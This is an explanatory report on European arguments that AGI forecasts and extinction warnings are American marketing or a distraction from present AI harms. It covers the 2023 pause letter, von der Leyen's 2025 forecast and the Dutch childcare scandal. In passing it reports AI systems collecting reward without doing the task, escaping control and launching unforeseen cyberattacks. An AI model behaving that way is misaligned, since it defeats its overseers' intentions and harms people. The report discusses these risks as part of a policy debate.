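# European criticism of AGI claims as American hype and marketing

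## What AGI is and how the argument over it reached Europe

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches or exceeds people across most intellectual work. Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds the best people in nearly every intellectual task. OpenAI, the American company that makes ChatGPT, has made AGI its mission, and in September 2026 its president, Greg Brockman, welcomed reporters to "the AGI era". Many European academics, journalists, campaigners, companies and officials see such announcements as marketing by American technology firms, or as a distraction from harm that AI already does. Other Europeans think this dismissal is dangerous. The two camps have argued over the EU's AI Act and the Paris AI summit of February 2025. Their argument changed in September 2026, when the European Commission backed a slowdown in the development of the most capable models.

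### Rival definitions

The term AGI is older than the companies that now use it. The AI Now Institute, a research group in New York, traces it to 1997, when it meant the opposite of "expert systems", programs that followed hand-written rules and worked only in narrow fields. AI was then in one of its slumps, and the AGI pioneer Ben Goertzel told George Musser in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent* that anyone who talked of building thinking machines risked ridicule. Goertzel and his colleagues expected superintelligence to follow AGI, because they saw no reason for machines to stop at human ability. Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, told Musser that many people now say AGI when they mean superintelligence, or even consciousness.

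OpenAI's 2018 charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable ...". Under this definition, a system could outperform every living mathematician and still not qualify as AGI if it needed constant supervision or did badly at most other paid jobs.

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) deliberately leaves out economic value and defines AGI as AI with the mental range and skill of a well-educated adult. It adapts psychologists' tests for people, splits intelligence into ten abilities worth 10% each, and adds up the scores. GPT-4, from 2023, scored 27% and GPT-5, from 2025, scored 57%. Both got zero for long-term memory storage, the ability to go on learning from new experience. Those models are old now, and the scores are less interesting than the method and who worked on it. The co-authors include Yoshua Bengio, who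 has warned that AI could cause human extinction, and Gary Marcus, one of the best-known American sceptics of the labs' claims, so people who disagree about nearly everything else in this debate can evidently agree on a way to measure AGI.

Others want a different yardstick altogether. François Chollet, a French computer scientist, defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system picks up new skills, and the latest of his ARC-AGI tests puts a model into unfamiliar environments without telling it the rules. Agüera y Arcas and the computer scientist Peter Norvig are far more permissive. They announced in 2023 that AGI had already arrived, because language models could do things that nobody had directly trained them to do. In Agüera y Arcas's view generality and level are separate matters: a pocket calculator is superhuman but narrow, while the first large language models were general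 though barely articulate. Four academics at the University of California San Diego reached a similar verdict in *Nature* in February 2026, writing that "by reasonable standards" generally intelligent systems exist, in a passage that Daily Nous quoted in *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*

GPT-6 Astra, the model that prompted Brockman's remark, shows how much verdicts can differ under these standards. *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (AGI Society, 2026) collects its results. On ARC-AGI-3, the model scored 62.7% in the standard set-up and 99.9% with software that let it keep its reasoning from one request to the next. It scored 97.6% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a mathematics test, but only 41.4% on AutomationBench, which *AGI 怎样才算真的来了？* (吴, 2026) describes as closer to real office work. People who accept all these figures can still disagree about whether the model is AGI.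 Someone who cares about coping with the unfamiliar may well say that it is, while someone who holds OpenAI to its charter will look at the office tasks and object that the model is not yet an autonomous worker.

A few days later, Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, declared that AGI had arrived. The AGI Society pointed out that neither he nor Brockman gave a definition or a test. When a reporter asked whether OpenAI was formally declaring AGI, Brockman called it a "mission concept or spiritual concept" (Siegler, *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*, 2026). Shortly before, according to 吴, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had come close to dismissing the term as irrelevant marketing language. His statement of the company's principles, *Our principles* (2026), mentions AGI twice without defining it.

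Aguilera Briones (2026), in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, tried to show more formally how the choice of definition affects the answer. The paper applies competing kinds of definition to one claim, that current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. The claim held only under a definition based on task performance. It did not hold under definitions based on learning efficiency or a full psychological profile, and it could not be judged under the economic kind without evidence that machines had replaced workers. Aguilera Briones chose the definitions and did the scoring alone, using evidence from 2024 and 2025, so the results illustrate the effect more than they measure it. Definitions also mattered in a real dispute over GPT-4. When Microsoft researchers reported "sparks" of AGI in the model in 2023, their critics largely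 agreed with them about what it did but disagreed about whether that counted as general intelligence.

### Timelines, risks and hype

A timeline is a forecast of when AGI or superintelligence will arrive, so it depends on how those terms are defined. In a survey that Aguilera Briones cites, AI researchers gave even odds that by 2047 unaided machines could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. They gave even odds of the full automation of labour by 2116, 69 years later, though the two events sound nearly identical. The dates themselves are poor guides now because the survey is from 2023. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field, attributes much of the apparent disagreement about timelines to differing definitions.

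Existential risk is the risk that AI causes human extinction or a permanent loss of human control. Present harms are the damage AI already does. Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, gave the US Congress typical examples of the present harms critics cite: fake text and images polluting public information; discrimination in housing, hiring and the courts; exploited workers; data theft; and the systems' carbon emissions and water use.

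Hype, finally, means claims about a technology that go beyond the evidence and help to attract money, customers or influence. Showing that AGI talk is good for business is therefore not enough to show that it is hype, because a forecast that helps a company raise billions may still turn out to be right. People with nothing to sell may also be badly wrong about AGI.

### Two traditions of worry

Researchers who worry about AI come from roughly two traditions. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (Roytburg and Miller, 2025) traces the origins of both. One of them, AI ethics, grew out of critical theory, applied ethics and the social study of science. Its researchers study systems already in use and ask whether they are fair, who is responsible for them, and whether the people affected can understand the systems' decisions. Their natural allies in Europe are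 digital-rights groups, which defend privacy, equality and other fundamental rights against misuse of technology.

AI safety developed around San Francisco, Oxford and London. Its founding figures include Eliezer Yudkowsky, a Californian writer who argues that any superintelligence built with current methods would escape control and kill everyone, and Nick Bostrom, a philosopher who spent much of his career at Oxford. Bostrom reasoned that superintelligence could turn out extremely well or extremely badly, so people had to work out how to align it with human interests before building it. Effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with limited money and effort, did much to shape the field. Researchers then began to study technical problems, such as how a system might collect its reward without doing the intended task and how people could supervise machines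 more capable than themselves.

If a hiring program keeps rejecting women, a safety researcher would tend to say that its designers specified the objective badly and got something they hadn't asked for. An ethics researcher would be more likely to ask who chose the objective, whose past decisions supplied the data, and whether the employer should be using such a program at all. Ethics researchers also complain that speculation about extinction takes money and attention away from people whom AI is hurting today. Those on the engineering side reply that demands for "justice" are hard to turn into changes to a model.

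Roytburg and Miller also measured the divide between safety and ethics research. They collected 6,442 papers on safety or ethics from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025 and mapped who had written with whom. About 83% of collaborations stayed within one camp, and 5% of the papers accounted for more than 85% of the links between the camps. The split is deep, but 51% of researchers with at least two papers had used the vocabulary of both fields.

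The signatories of a 2023 statement also don't fit neatly into one camp. The organisers of FAccT, the main academic conference on fairness, accountability and transparency in computing, urged policymakers to act on years of research into harmful systems "of all levels of complexity and capability". More than 250 people signed, including scholars from Delft, Eindhoven, Utrecht, Edinburgh, Pisa and Sciences Po in Paris, and Kris Shrishak of the Irish Council for Civil Liberties. Haydn Belfield, who worked at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, also signed.

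### 2023: the letter, the sentence and the summit

Until 2023 this was mostly an argument among specialists. *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), an open letter from the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit that campaigns on large-scale risks, brought it to the general public. The letter is dated 22 March, about a week after OpenAI released GPT-4. Its signatories, eventually 31,810, asked all AI labs to stop training anything more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and asked governments to impose a moratorium if the labs refused. They worried about propaganda, lost jobs and "nonhuman minds that might eventually outnumber, outsmart, obsolete and replace us".

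The first work in the letter's references was "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots", a 2021 paper on the harms of large language models by Bender, the computer scientist Timnit Gebru and two colleagues. The four replied in a statement that the research institute DAIR published and Fox Business quoted in *Tech experts slam letter calling for AI pause that cited their research*. They agreed with some of the letter's recommendations, such as ways to tell synthetic media from real, but said that "fearmongering and AI hype" overshadowed them. They wrote that the harms come from the people and corporations that deploy automated systems. Their co-author Margaret Mitchell told Reuters, for *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*, that "ignoring active harms right now is a privilege that some of us don't have". Reuters also noted that Elon Musk's foundation was a major donor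 to the institute behind the letter. Within days of the letter, the four, based mostly in the United States, had outlined nearly every later European objection.

On 30 May the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit in San Francisco, published a one-sentence statement that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" alongside risks such as pandemics and nuclear war. Goudarzi (2023), writing in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, counted more than 350 signatories at the launch. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) lists among them the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, who are two of the most cited computer scientists in the world, and Kersti Kaljulaid, a former president of Estonia. No leader from Meta signed. Dan Hendrycks, the center's director, said in the same release that the world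 also had to deal with immediate risks such as misinformation. Many critics mainly remembered that executives had warned about the product they were racing to build.

Governments took up the subject that autumn. On 1 and 2 November the United Kingdom held the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, and the UK government (2023) announced an agreement between 28 countries and the European Union. France, Germany, Ireland, Italy, the Netherlands and Spain took part. In *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), the governments acknowledged that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm" and mentioned problems of control. They also gave a paragraph to fairness, bias, privacy and transparency. The words AGI, superintelligence and extinction do not appear. Both traditions could find some of their concerns in the text, which committed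 the governments to little beyond shared research, national policies and further meetings.

The argument over AGI reached Brussels while the EU was already negotiating its AI Act. The European Commission, the EU's executive, proposes such laws and oversees how governments and companies apply them. The European Parliament, whose members voters elect directly, and the Council, made up of ministers from the national governments, can amend the proposals and must both approve them.

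### How European is the European view?

This report uses "European" to name a tendency in the criticism, much of which comes from America. Its most familiar form is probably *The Myth of AGI* (Hanna and Bender, 2025), in which Alex Hanna, a sociologist at DAIR, and Bender argue that AGI is a vague term whose definitions shift to suit whoever is raising money. They point to a leaked agreement in which OpenAI and Microsoft tied AGI to $100 billion in profit. (Brockman now says that no contract depends on the term.) They argue that this vagueness helps executives, who can promise future abundance to collect private and public money while escaping responsibility for what their products do now. In their view, people who predict that AI will end in catastrophe believe the same myth. The AI Now Institute similarly argues that warnings of extinction make flawed systems look all-powerful, which encourages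 people to buy them and governments to race for them.

Many Europeans reject this criticism. Kaljulaid signed the extinction statement, as did Demis Hassabis, the British head of London-based Google DeepMind. Yarin Gal of Oxford and Matthias Hein of Tübingen helped to write the definition of AGI that Hendrycks and Song published, which makes little sense unless one thinks the term can mean something. Jaan Tallinn, an Estonian programmer who helped to build Skype, was another co-author. He also co-founded the Future of Life Institute, whose letter started the public quarrel.

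## The case that AGI forecasts are marketing

### One line in a budget speech

On 20 May 2025 Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, called for a more flexible long-term EU budget. Officials had designed the current one in 2019 and 2020 and allocated 90% of it from the start, which left little for surprises. AI was her first example of a surprise, followed by storms, floods and heatwaves. When the budget was designed, she said, "we thought AI would only approach human reasoning around 2050", but the Commission now expected it "already next year". She gave no source for the forecast and didn't use the words AGI or superintelligence (von der Leyen, 2025, *Speech by President von der Leyen at the Annual EU Budget Conference*).

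The Irish Council for Civil Liberties (ICCL), a human-rights group in Dublin, asked the Commission for the documents behind the forecast and received an answer about three months later. According to L'Indipendente's *La Commissione Europea si allinea ufficialmente alla voce delle Big Tech* (2025), the Commission cited its staff's professional knowledge and the scientific literature, and named four experts: Sam Altman of OpenAI, Jensen Huang of Nvidia, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, and Yoshua Bengio. The first three run American companies. The answer also contained a link associated with ChatGPT, so ICCL complained to the European Ombudsman, who investigates maladministration in EU bodies. It alleged that the Commission was using a chatbot to write public documents without admitting it.

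On 10 November, ICCL published an open letter to von der Leyen. MLex's *European Commission asked by 73 scientists to withdraw 'AI hype' statement* (2025) described the first signatories as scientists from Europe, the UK and North America. Within days, more than 200 people had signed. Lapra, a commenter on the forum Hacker News, listed some of the better-qualified signatories, including Olivia Guest and Iris van Rooij, who study the mind with computational models, and Dagmar Monett, a professor of computer science. Alex Hanna, who wrote *The Myth of AGI* with Emily Bender, also signed.

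The signatories told von der Leyen that her statement was "unscientific and inaccurate". They wrote that she had relied on predictions by Amodei, Huang and Altman that were "marketing statements driven by profit-motive and ideology". The Czech blog post *AI a velká očekávání (4)* (2025) reprints the passage. In their view, she was damaging Europe's reputation for reliable science and helping to inflate a speculative bubble. They were also concerned about the Commission's staff. CADE Project's *Scientists urge European Commission to retract “unscientific” AI claims* points out that the Commission regulates AI companies and buys their products, so its officials have to be able to judge what the companies tell them. The signatories asked von der Leyen to retract the statement, evaluate marketing claims about AI diligently, and seek impartial scientific evidence in future.

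A Commission spokesperson replied that the Commission was not predicting human-level AI for the following year, only saying that "progress is moving faster than older forecasts suggested", and that responsible planning meant preparing for different scenarios, according to RTÉ's *Scientists call on EU Commission President to withdraw AI comment*. This is much more cautious than "we expect this to happen already next year". Perhaps von der Leyen never meant human-level AI, since a system can approach human reasoning without reaching it. But she hadn't said how close would count, so nobody could have checked the forecast. Press coverage then made the claim stronger. MLex had her claiming that AI would reach human-level reasoning, and Combs (2025), in *Ursula von der Leyen urged to retract AI comments on superintelligence*, treated the line as a statement about superintelligence. The Commission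 did not become more wary of the labs afterwards, and in September 2026 von der Leyen offered to convene them for talks on a slowdown, according to Stanciuc's *Ursula Von der Leyen backs AI slowdown in State of the Union* (2026).

### The argument, step by step

The letter and much of the European commentary around it share an argument that goes roughly like this:

1. The people who forecast AGI profit when others believe the forecast.
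2. No independent evidence supports it.
3. Human-like language about AI models makes buyers and investors think the models can do more than they can.
4. So public officials should not repeat the forecast.

The signatories made most of this case, but the point about language comes more from critics in Spain and Ireland. The steps in the argument can be judged separately, and some are much better supported than others.

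### Who gains from the forecast

Few would deny that Altman, Amodei and Huang benefit when people believe them. James O'Sullivan, a lecturer in digital humanities at University College Cork, explains how that belief brings in money in *The Politics Of Superintelligence*, a December 2025 essay in *Noema* magazine. He writes that the leading AI companies haven't shown they can consistently cover their costs, but that the normal measures of a business may no longer matter if you are building humanity's last invention. He thinks this explains why Microsoft would put $13 billion into OpenAI, which some estimates then valued at $500 billion. He also criticises Anthropic, calling its promises of caution "elaborate safety theatre".

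O'Sullivan also thinks the dates are suspiciously convenient. Forecasters tend to put AGI five to 20 years away, near enough to justify huge investment now but too far off for anyone to be held accountable yet. The French journalist Thibault Prévost makes the commercial argument in the subtitle of his 2024 book, *Les Prophètes de l'IA*, which translates as "why Silicon Valley sells us the apocalypse".

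A financial interest is a reason to discount what someone says. How much to discount it depends on what the person would have said without the interest, and on whether people without it say the same. When the signatories listed the people von der Leyen had relied on, they left out Bengio, a professor at the University of Montreal. They should have included him, because he is the only one of the four experts who doesn't fit their explanation. But citing him doesn't support the forecast either, since the Commission could cite him on AI progress even if he had never predicted human reasoning for 2026.

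O'Sullivan's own history of the idea raises a similar problem. He traces it to the mathematician John von Neumann, who spoke of machines that would improve their own design, to I. J. Good in the 1960s, and then to Eliezer Yudkowsky's circle and Nick Bostrom. None of them was selling an AI product. Money may explain why the idea spread so far after 2015, but it explains much less about why anyone believed it in the first place. He answers that philanthropists close to effective altruism also paid for research on AI risk, and that universities and young researchers went where the funding and prestige were. This is plausible, but if grants and prestige count as interests, nearly everyone paid for an opinion about AI has an interest, including the critics. Some Dutch academics have at least applied the test to universities in their own country. Their *Open Letter* (2025) calls on those universities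 to rethink any direct financial relationship with AI companies.

The suspicion about dates also fits von der Leyen's sentence badly, because customers who are promised something "next year" will soon find out whether the promise was true. O'Sullivan might reply that researchers have promised human-level AI within a couple of decades since the middle of the last century, and people still listen. But people didn't always listen during AI's slumps, so broken promises do seem to hurt the field eventually.

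### What counts as independent evidence

The signatories objected that the executives' statements did not come from "empirical evidence and formal proof". Formal proof is a strange thing to ask of a forecast, because nobody can prove that something will happen next year. A forecaster can only point to trends, explain the reasoning and show how earlier forecasts turned out. The demand for evidence is fairer, but the fact that Altman or Huang offered none isn't enough to establish the premise. It holds only if people without a stake have looked for support and failed to find it.

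In November 2025 the signatories had a reasonable case on this point. AI researchers surveyed in 2023 gave even odds that machines would beat human workers at every task by 2047. That is close to the 2050 date von der Leyen had just rejected, so the old forecast was less obsolete than she made it sound. The survey doesn't settle the matter, because a machine could approach human reasoning long before it could take over every job. But she moved the date from 2050 to 2026 without giving the explanation that such a large change needed.

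Senén Barro, who directs an AI research centre at the University of Santiago de Compostela, raised a further difficulty in September 2026 but did not fully draw out its consequence. He was speaking at a press briefing by the Science Media Centre Spain, which puts journalists in touch with researchers. Since the letter, OpenAI had released GPT-6 Astra and announced that it had solved one of the Millennium Problems, a set of famous open questions in mathematics, while mathematicians accused it of plagiarism. A former Anthropic employee had warned that AI could wipe out humanity before the end of the decade, and several chief executives had called for a slowdown.

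Barro said there was no basis for claiming that an existential risk was imminent. According to SMC España's *Artificial intelligence, its 'superpowers' and the doomsday narrative* (2026), he also said that academic research had fallen out of step with the most advanced AI. He blamed the neglect of public investment and said the companies' secrecy made it hard to know what was going on. If he's right, the lack of independent evidence is a weaker argument against the companies' claims than the critics suppose, because professors who can't see inside a lab can neither confirm nor rule out what its chief executive says about next year's model.

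Some independent experts had already taken up the subject. Eight days before the briefing, del Castillo reported in *¿Puede la IA perder el control y amenazar a la humanidad?* (2026) that the main international panel of AI experts, convened by the United Nations, considered a loss of control over AI a real possibility with catastrophic consequences. The panel's warning was about control, so it does not support any particular date for AGI, but it does make it hard to argue that only companies with something to sell are worried.

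### Human words for machines

Ramón López de Mántaras, founder of the AI research institute at Spain's national research council, the CSIC, made the argument about language most clearly at the same briefing. He said that when people attribute human capabilities to models, they present them as extraordinarily advanced and autonomous, which exaggerates the technology in the eyes of investors, customers and the public. "This anthropomorphism becomes a marketing ploy," he concluded. He wasn't talking about von der Leyen, but her phrase "human reasoning" is an example of such language.

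Policymakers had been using such language for some time. In April 2023 the London think tank Chatham House (2023) objected that policy papers usually define AI as computer technology that can do tasks which ordinarily require human intelligence. It called this definition ideological rather than technical, because it stretches AI policy to cover machines that may not exist for years, if ever. It added that some governments assumed as a matter of policy that machine intelligence would keep growing until it reached AGI. O'Sullivan makes a related complaint about newer vocabulary, arguing that public debate moved from "AI" to "AGI" as if one naturally led to the other. On this view, people who worry about "alignment", which means getting AI to do what humans want, already assume that superhuman AI is coming and that the difficulty is technical.

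The premise is true only if the words overstate what models can do, and investors and customers believe them and spend differently as a result. All this is believable, but neither López de Mántaras nor O'Sullivan measures it. A professional investor who hears that a model "reasons" may ask how it performs. Some results are also impressive however they are described. Mathematicians can check a model's proof line by line without first deciding whether the model was reasoning. The charge of inflation is much stronger when someone uses a human term in place of a result, as in the budget speech.

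López de Mántaras also summed up the talk of AI's dangers as marketing, distraction and "an attempt to shirk responsibility". Describing a model as if it had a will of its own makes its maker look less responsible when something goes wrong. Agencia SINC's *Distracción, 'marketing' y cero responsabilidades* reports that the three speakers wanted recent hacks by language models treated as "cybercrimes", with direct legal liability for the developers. López de Mántaras thought slowing the field down would not be enough, and wanted to redirect it towards more specific and controllable tools, such as AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins.

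According to Agencia SINC, all three regarded talk of extinction as a smokescreen, but they described the dangers of AI differently. Barro doubted the existential risk but thought AI had become capable and autonomous enough to be a real worry, especially in cybersecurity. He said the companies were getting out of hand, and compared them to carmakers who keep adding engine power while nobody improves the roads, the signs or the driving lessons. Nuria Oliver, who directs the research institute ELLIS Alicante, said the tools were already dangerous. Apart from people deliberately using them for cyberattacks, she was most troubled that models could launch such attacks without anyone having foreseen it. AI safety researchers worry about much the same thing, so it is hard to call their subject a smokescreen while also saying that today's models already launch attacks nobody expected, unless the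 objection is only to the word "extinction".

### What officials may repeat

Jason Walsh, a columnist for the Irish site TechCentral, reaches the conclusion with the fewest assumptions. In *Politicians like experts, AI has visionaries, and that's a problem*, Walsh (2025) recalls telling a friend that a health minister need not be a doctor, because doctors are an interest group too. He sees the AI industry the same way. What its leaders tell politicians may or may not be true, but it is "partial and intended to extract maximum advantage". The argument is strong because he doesn't have to show that the forecast is false, or even that it lacks evidence. But it would also apply to drug companies talking about drugs, and health ministries regularly listen to them and then get their claims checked independently. By itself, the argument is a reason for officials to seek a second opinion before repeating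 what the industry tells them.

The Commission's best defence is that governments sometimes have to prepare for things that may never happen. An official who ignores a forecast because of who made it will be badly prepared if it comes true. This is a good reason to plan for AGI as one possibility among several, but von der Leyen presented it as what the Commission expected. Her case for a flexible budget didn't need the forecast. It needed only the next sentence of her speech, where she said it was "simply impossible to determine today where innovation will lead us". The title of Garibay-Petersen, Lorimer and Menzat's (2025) study of what influential technology commentators say about AI, *Creating certainty where there is none*, could also be a criticism of the speech.

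A week after the letter, Kris Shrishak of ICCL and Abeba Birhane, who leads a laboratory on AI accountability at Trinity College Dublin, argued in *AI Hype Is Steering EU Policy Off Course* (2025) that such claims affect policy and that "these speculations are not mere words". They quote the Commission's AI Continent plan, which says that the next generation of models should bring a leap in capabilities "towards Artificial General Intelligence". They also object to the Commission's Apply AI strategy, under which organisations are supposed to consider AI as a possible solution whenever they make strategic or policy decisions. They note that Karsten Wildberger, Germany's minister for digitalisation, gave no evidence when he said that machines had for the first time surpassed humans in intelligence, and that he endorsed Huang in a speech about making Europe less dependent on foreign technology.

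They then turn to what the speculation costs:

- The Commission expects its own generative AI project, GPT@EC, to cost about €7 million over three years.
- The project uses existing cloud contracts, for which the Commission paid Amazon Web Services and Microsoft nearly €200 million between 2020 and 2024.
- The EU wants to triple its data-centre capacity in five to seven years. In Ireland, data centres already used 22% of the country's electricity in 2024, and around Dublin they used 48% in 2023.

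The best evidence Shrishak and Birhane give is the quotation from the AI Continent plan, which shows that the language of AGI had spread from company announcements to an official document. The costs are weaker evidence, because most of them would exist even if nobody believed in AGI. The cloud payments began in 2020, more than two years before ChatGPT. Data centres also support websites, banking and video streaming, and a government that didn't believe in AGI might still want more of them for ordinary AI. To show that hype affected spending, Shrishak and Birhane would need to cite a decision that officials justified by the prospect of AGI and would otherwise have made differently, but they cite none.

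### Impossible, distant or not credible

European critics of AGI forecasts may think that AGI is impossible, that it isn't near, or that the people forecasting it aren't credible. These views are often conflated, but it matters which of them a critic holds.

Few of these critics say that AGI is impossible. The most developed argument for something close to that is in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, a 2024 paper by van Rooij and Guest, who both signed the letter, and four colleagues. They imagine an engineer who can collect as many examples of human behaviour as she likes and wants a learning method that will turn them into a program that behaves like a person. They prove that no efficient method can solve this problem in general, unless a widely held conjecture in computer science is false. They conclude that a human-like machine might be possible in principle,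 but that nobody could build one this way with realistic resources. Michael Guerzhoy, a computer scientist in Toronto, objected that the proof covers arbitrary patterns of behaviour, while real human behaviour may have structure that makes it far easier to learn. This objection is serious because programs routinely solve practical cases of problems that are intractable in general. But one can sign a letter against von der Leyen's forecast without accepting the proof. Hanna, for example, argues instead that AGI is too vague for anyone to forecast.

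The claim that AGI is not near is more common. The signatories of the November letter implied some version of it when they called the statement "inaccurate". Their claim was also a forecast, since the year in question was still seven weeks away. Barro made the narrower claim that no existential risk was imminent. Chatham House's phrase "if they ever do" leaves open both whether AGI is possible and when it might arrive.

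Nearly all of these critics doubt the people making AGI forecasts. That doubt is Walsh's whole case and the main part of what Shrishak, Birhane and López de Mántaras argue. O'Sullivan shares it, but his argument goes beyond hype. He thinks the forecasts may partly fulfil themselves, because money and researchers go to AGI projects, other approaches are left short of both, and "the future narrows to match the prediction". He also complains that people who accept AGI as inevitable stop asking whether anyone should build it, which suggests that he isn't sure it is impossible.

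A critic who only distrusts the people making AGI forecasts has no grounds for saying that AGI is far away. Altman's forecast could turn out to be right even if he made it to sell something. The signatories blurred this distinction when they went from questioning the executives' motives to calling the forecast "inaccurate". If the forecast came from interested parties and nobody had checked it, von der Leyen should have withdrawn it and looked for better evidence, as they asked. But to show that it was wrong, they needed an argument about what AI could do.

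## The case that extinction warnings distract from present harms

Some European critics would object to extinction warnings even if they thought AGI was possible. Parliaments, regulators and newspapers have limited time, and the critics argue that if they spend much of it on extinction, they will neglect harm that researchers have already documented, which will benefit the companies responsible. *Big bang, low bar* quotes the editors of the journal *Nature*, who told people in June 2023 to stop talking about AI doomsday and wrote that "fearmongering narratives about existential risks are not constructive".

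Critics claim that concern about extinction pushes out concern about present harms. Researchers can test this claim now, which sets this disagreement apart from most others about AGI. The results so far don't favour the critics, but nobody has yet tested the most plausible version of their claim.

### Discrimination before extinction

Margrethe Vestager, then the European Commission executive vice-president responsible for competition and digital policy, was one of the most senior officials to rank the dangers of extinction and discrimination. In June 2023, within weeks of the extinction statement, she told the BBC that AI was unlikely to wipe out humanity but that discrimination was a serious risk. According to Global Government Forum's *AI could deny vulnerable citizens public services, fears EU chief*, she was thinking of banks that use AI to decide who gets a mortgage, and of local social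 services. She said people should not lose out because of their gender, colour or postal code.

By April 2024 Vestager had become more worried about humanity as a whole. She now called AI's decisions about people's jobs, loans and medical treatment "individual existential risks", and thought that dealing with those first would give governments "a much better go" at threats to everyone. Axios' *AI is repeating A-bomb's story, says EU tech overseer* (2024) also reports that she compared the moment to 1955, when countries could no longer ignore nuclear safety. She didn't explain why starting with the smaller threats would help, but one plausible reason is that a regulator who has learned to inspect a credit-scoring system will have some of the staff and legal powers needed to inspect something more dangerous. If so, the two kinds of work support each other, and the disagreement is only about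 which to do first.

### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

The harm Vestager feared from social services had already happened in the Netherlands. From 2013 the Dutch tax authority used a program that scored applications for childcare benefit by how likely they were to be wrong or fraudulent, and staff examined those with high scores. The scores depended partly on whether an applicant was a Dutch citizen, which the country's data protection authority condemned as discriminatory in 2020. Officials treated families as fraudsters over mistakes as small as a missing signature and made them pay back everything they had received, often tens of thousands of euros. Mark Rutte's government resigned over the affair in January 2021.

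The Dutch state is still paying for the childcare benefits scandal. The budget for redress is heading towards €12 billion and thousands of objections are unanswered, according to NPO Radio 1's *Staatssecretaris toeslagenaffaire Palmen wil zichzelf overbodig maken*. Sandra Palmen, the junior minister in charge, hopes to finish by the end of 2027. That looks optimistic, because four in five victims take their claims to one foundation, SGH. Dagblad010's *Vertraging dreigt bij toeslagenherstel, Palmen grijpt weer in* (2026) reports that SGH was settling about 300 claims a month in September 2026, when it needed to settle at least 675. The bill may also grow, because the district court in The Hague held the state liable for harm to the children of an affected parent in a ruling published on 25 November 2026, as Van Dijk, Ergin and Mathlouti (2026) noted in parliamentary questions.

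The number of victims is less certain than the cost. Seven people closely involved in assessing the parents' cases told the newspaper NRC that the finance ministry had wrongly recognised at least 20,000 parents as victims. Each of these parents received €30,000 or more, so the errors cost at least €600 million. Hart van Nederland's *Duizenden toeslagenouders kregen onterecht compensatie, hoeven niets terug te betalen* (2026) adds that senior officials and politicians ignored internal warnings about the errors, and that real victims waited longer for help as a result.

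The scandal shows how much damage a fairly simple scoring program can do when officials trust it and the rules are harsh. The program only chose whom to check, and people decided to demand all the money back. One can think such systems deserve strict supervision without believing in AGI.

The Dutch case is weak evidence of distraction, though. The Rutte government fell more than two years before the open letter calling for a pause, when hardly any politician was talking about superintelligence, so extinction warnings don't explain why Dutch officials neglected these families. A critic could answer that supervisors may miss the next scandal because they are busy with speculation about the future. That is possible, but it needs separate evidence.

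### AlgorithmWatch's two explanations

AlgorithmWatch, a research and campaign group in Berlin and Zurich, has published two explanations of how extinction warnings crowd out other concerns. One is that a style of moral reasoning is to blame, and the other is that AI companies are.

The group's position paper, *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, is less hostile to AI safety than its title suggests. Loi, Müller and Spielkamp (2025) write that they take long-term risks seriously, including those from increasingly powerful models, but they object to treating AGI as inevitable and making it the sole focus. They also accept that research on long-term safety and work on holding companies accountable today could, in theory, inform each other.

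Loi and colleagues argue that this cooperation fails because of longtermism, which they define as the idea that effects on the far future should dominate decisions now. If a trillion people could live in the future provided humanity survives, cutting the risk of extinction by one percentage point would save ten billion lives on average, more than the number of people alive today. By this reasoning, reducing that risk outweighs any good that a hospital or a court case about a biased hiring program could do. The calculation also leaves out a person's right to fair treatment, because rights can't be added up and traded. Loi and colleagues conclude that the two agendas stay at odds "because one framework is designed to override the other".

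This is a fair criticism of strict longtermism, but people can fear extinction without being longtermists. If AI had a 1% chance of killing everyone now alive, the expected toll would be about 80 million people, not counting future generations. Loi and colleagues make a better objection, which is to the 1% itself. Such estimates rest on expert opinion because nobody can observe how often superintelligence causes extinction, and putting them into a formula makes a guess look like a measurement. Still, the true risk could be higher than 1% as well as lower.

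Loi and colleagues also suspect that longtermists favour dangers with short causal chains, which are easier to model. Human rights violations could weaken democracies, which might then fail to cooperate against an existential threat. Loi and colleagues find this route to disaster about as plausible as an AI that escapes control, but think longtermists give it far less attention. They admit that establishing how common this bias is would take empirical research.

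Kayser-Bril (2026), AlgorithmWatch's head of journalism, was much harder on the companies in *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy*, published in April 2026. The article starts with a December 1953 meeting at the Plaza Hotel in New York, where American cigarette executives decided to ask for more research instead of directly fighting the findings about smoking. Other industries copied them. In his account, AI executives do something new by talking about a future catastrophe, which makes present harm look small and suggests that only they can control what they have built. He points out that even the nuclear industry, which has real catastrophes to worry about, always played its risks down.

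Much of Kayser-Bril's evidence is about timing. He writes that before 2023, official documents on AI risk dealt with proven problems, and he cites a US government text from 2016 and a Commission text from 2021 that don't mention the collapse of society. In March 2023, while the EU was negotiating the AI Act, Elon Musk and other executives called for a pause that none of them observed. That September, von der Leyen repeated the extinction statement in a speech to the European Parliament, and seconds later she praised the voluntary rules that American AI companies had designed. Kayser-Bril thinks Musk had used the same trick before, when he promoted the hyperloop, a transport system that existed only in theory, to stop plans for high-speed rail in California.

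The sequence of events fits a deliberate strategy, but it would look much the same if GPT-4 had simply alarmed people. Kayser-Bril thinks it more likely that executives noticed how well the story worked and pushed it than that they made a secret agreement. But he gives no document or testimony showing that they wanted to suppress discussion of discrimination. If they did, they had limited success in Brussels, where the final AI Act kept strict rules for AI in hiring, credit scoring and public services.

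### How scarce is attention?

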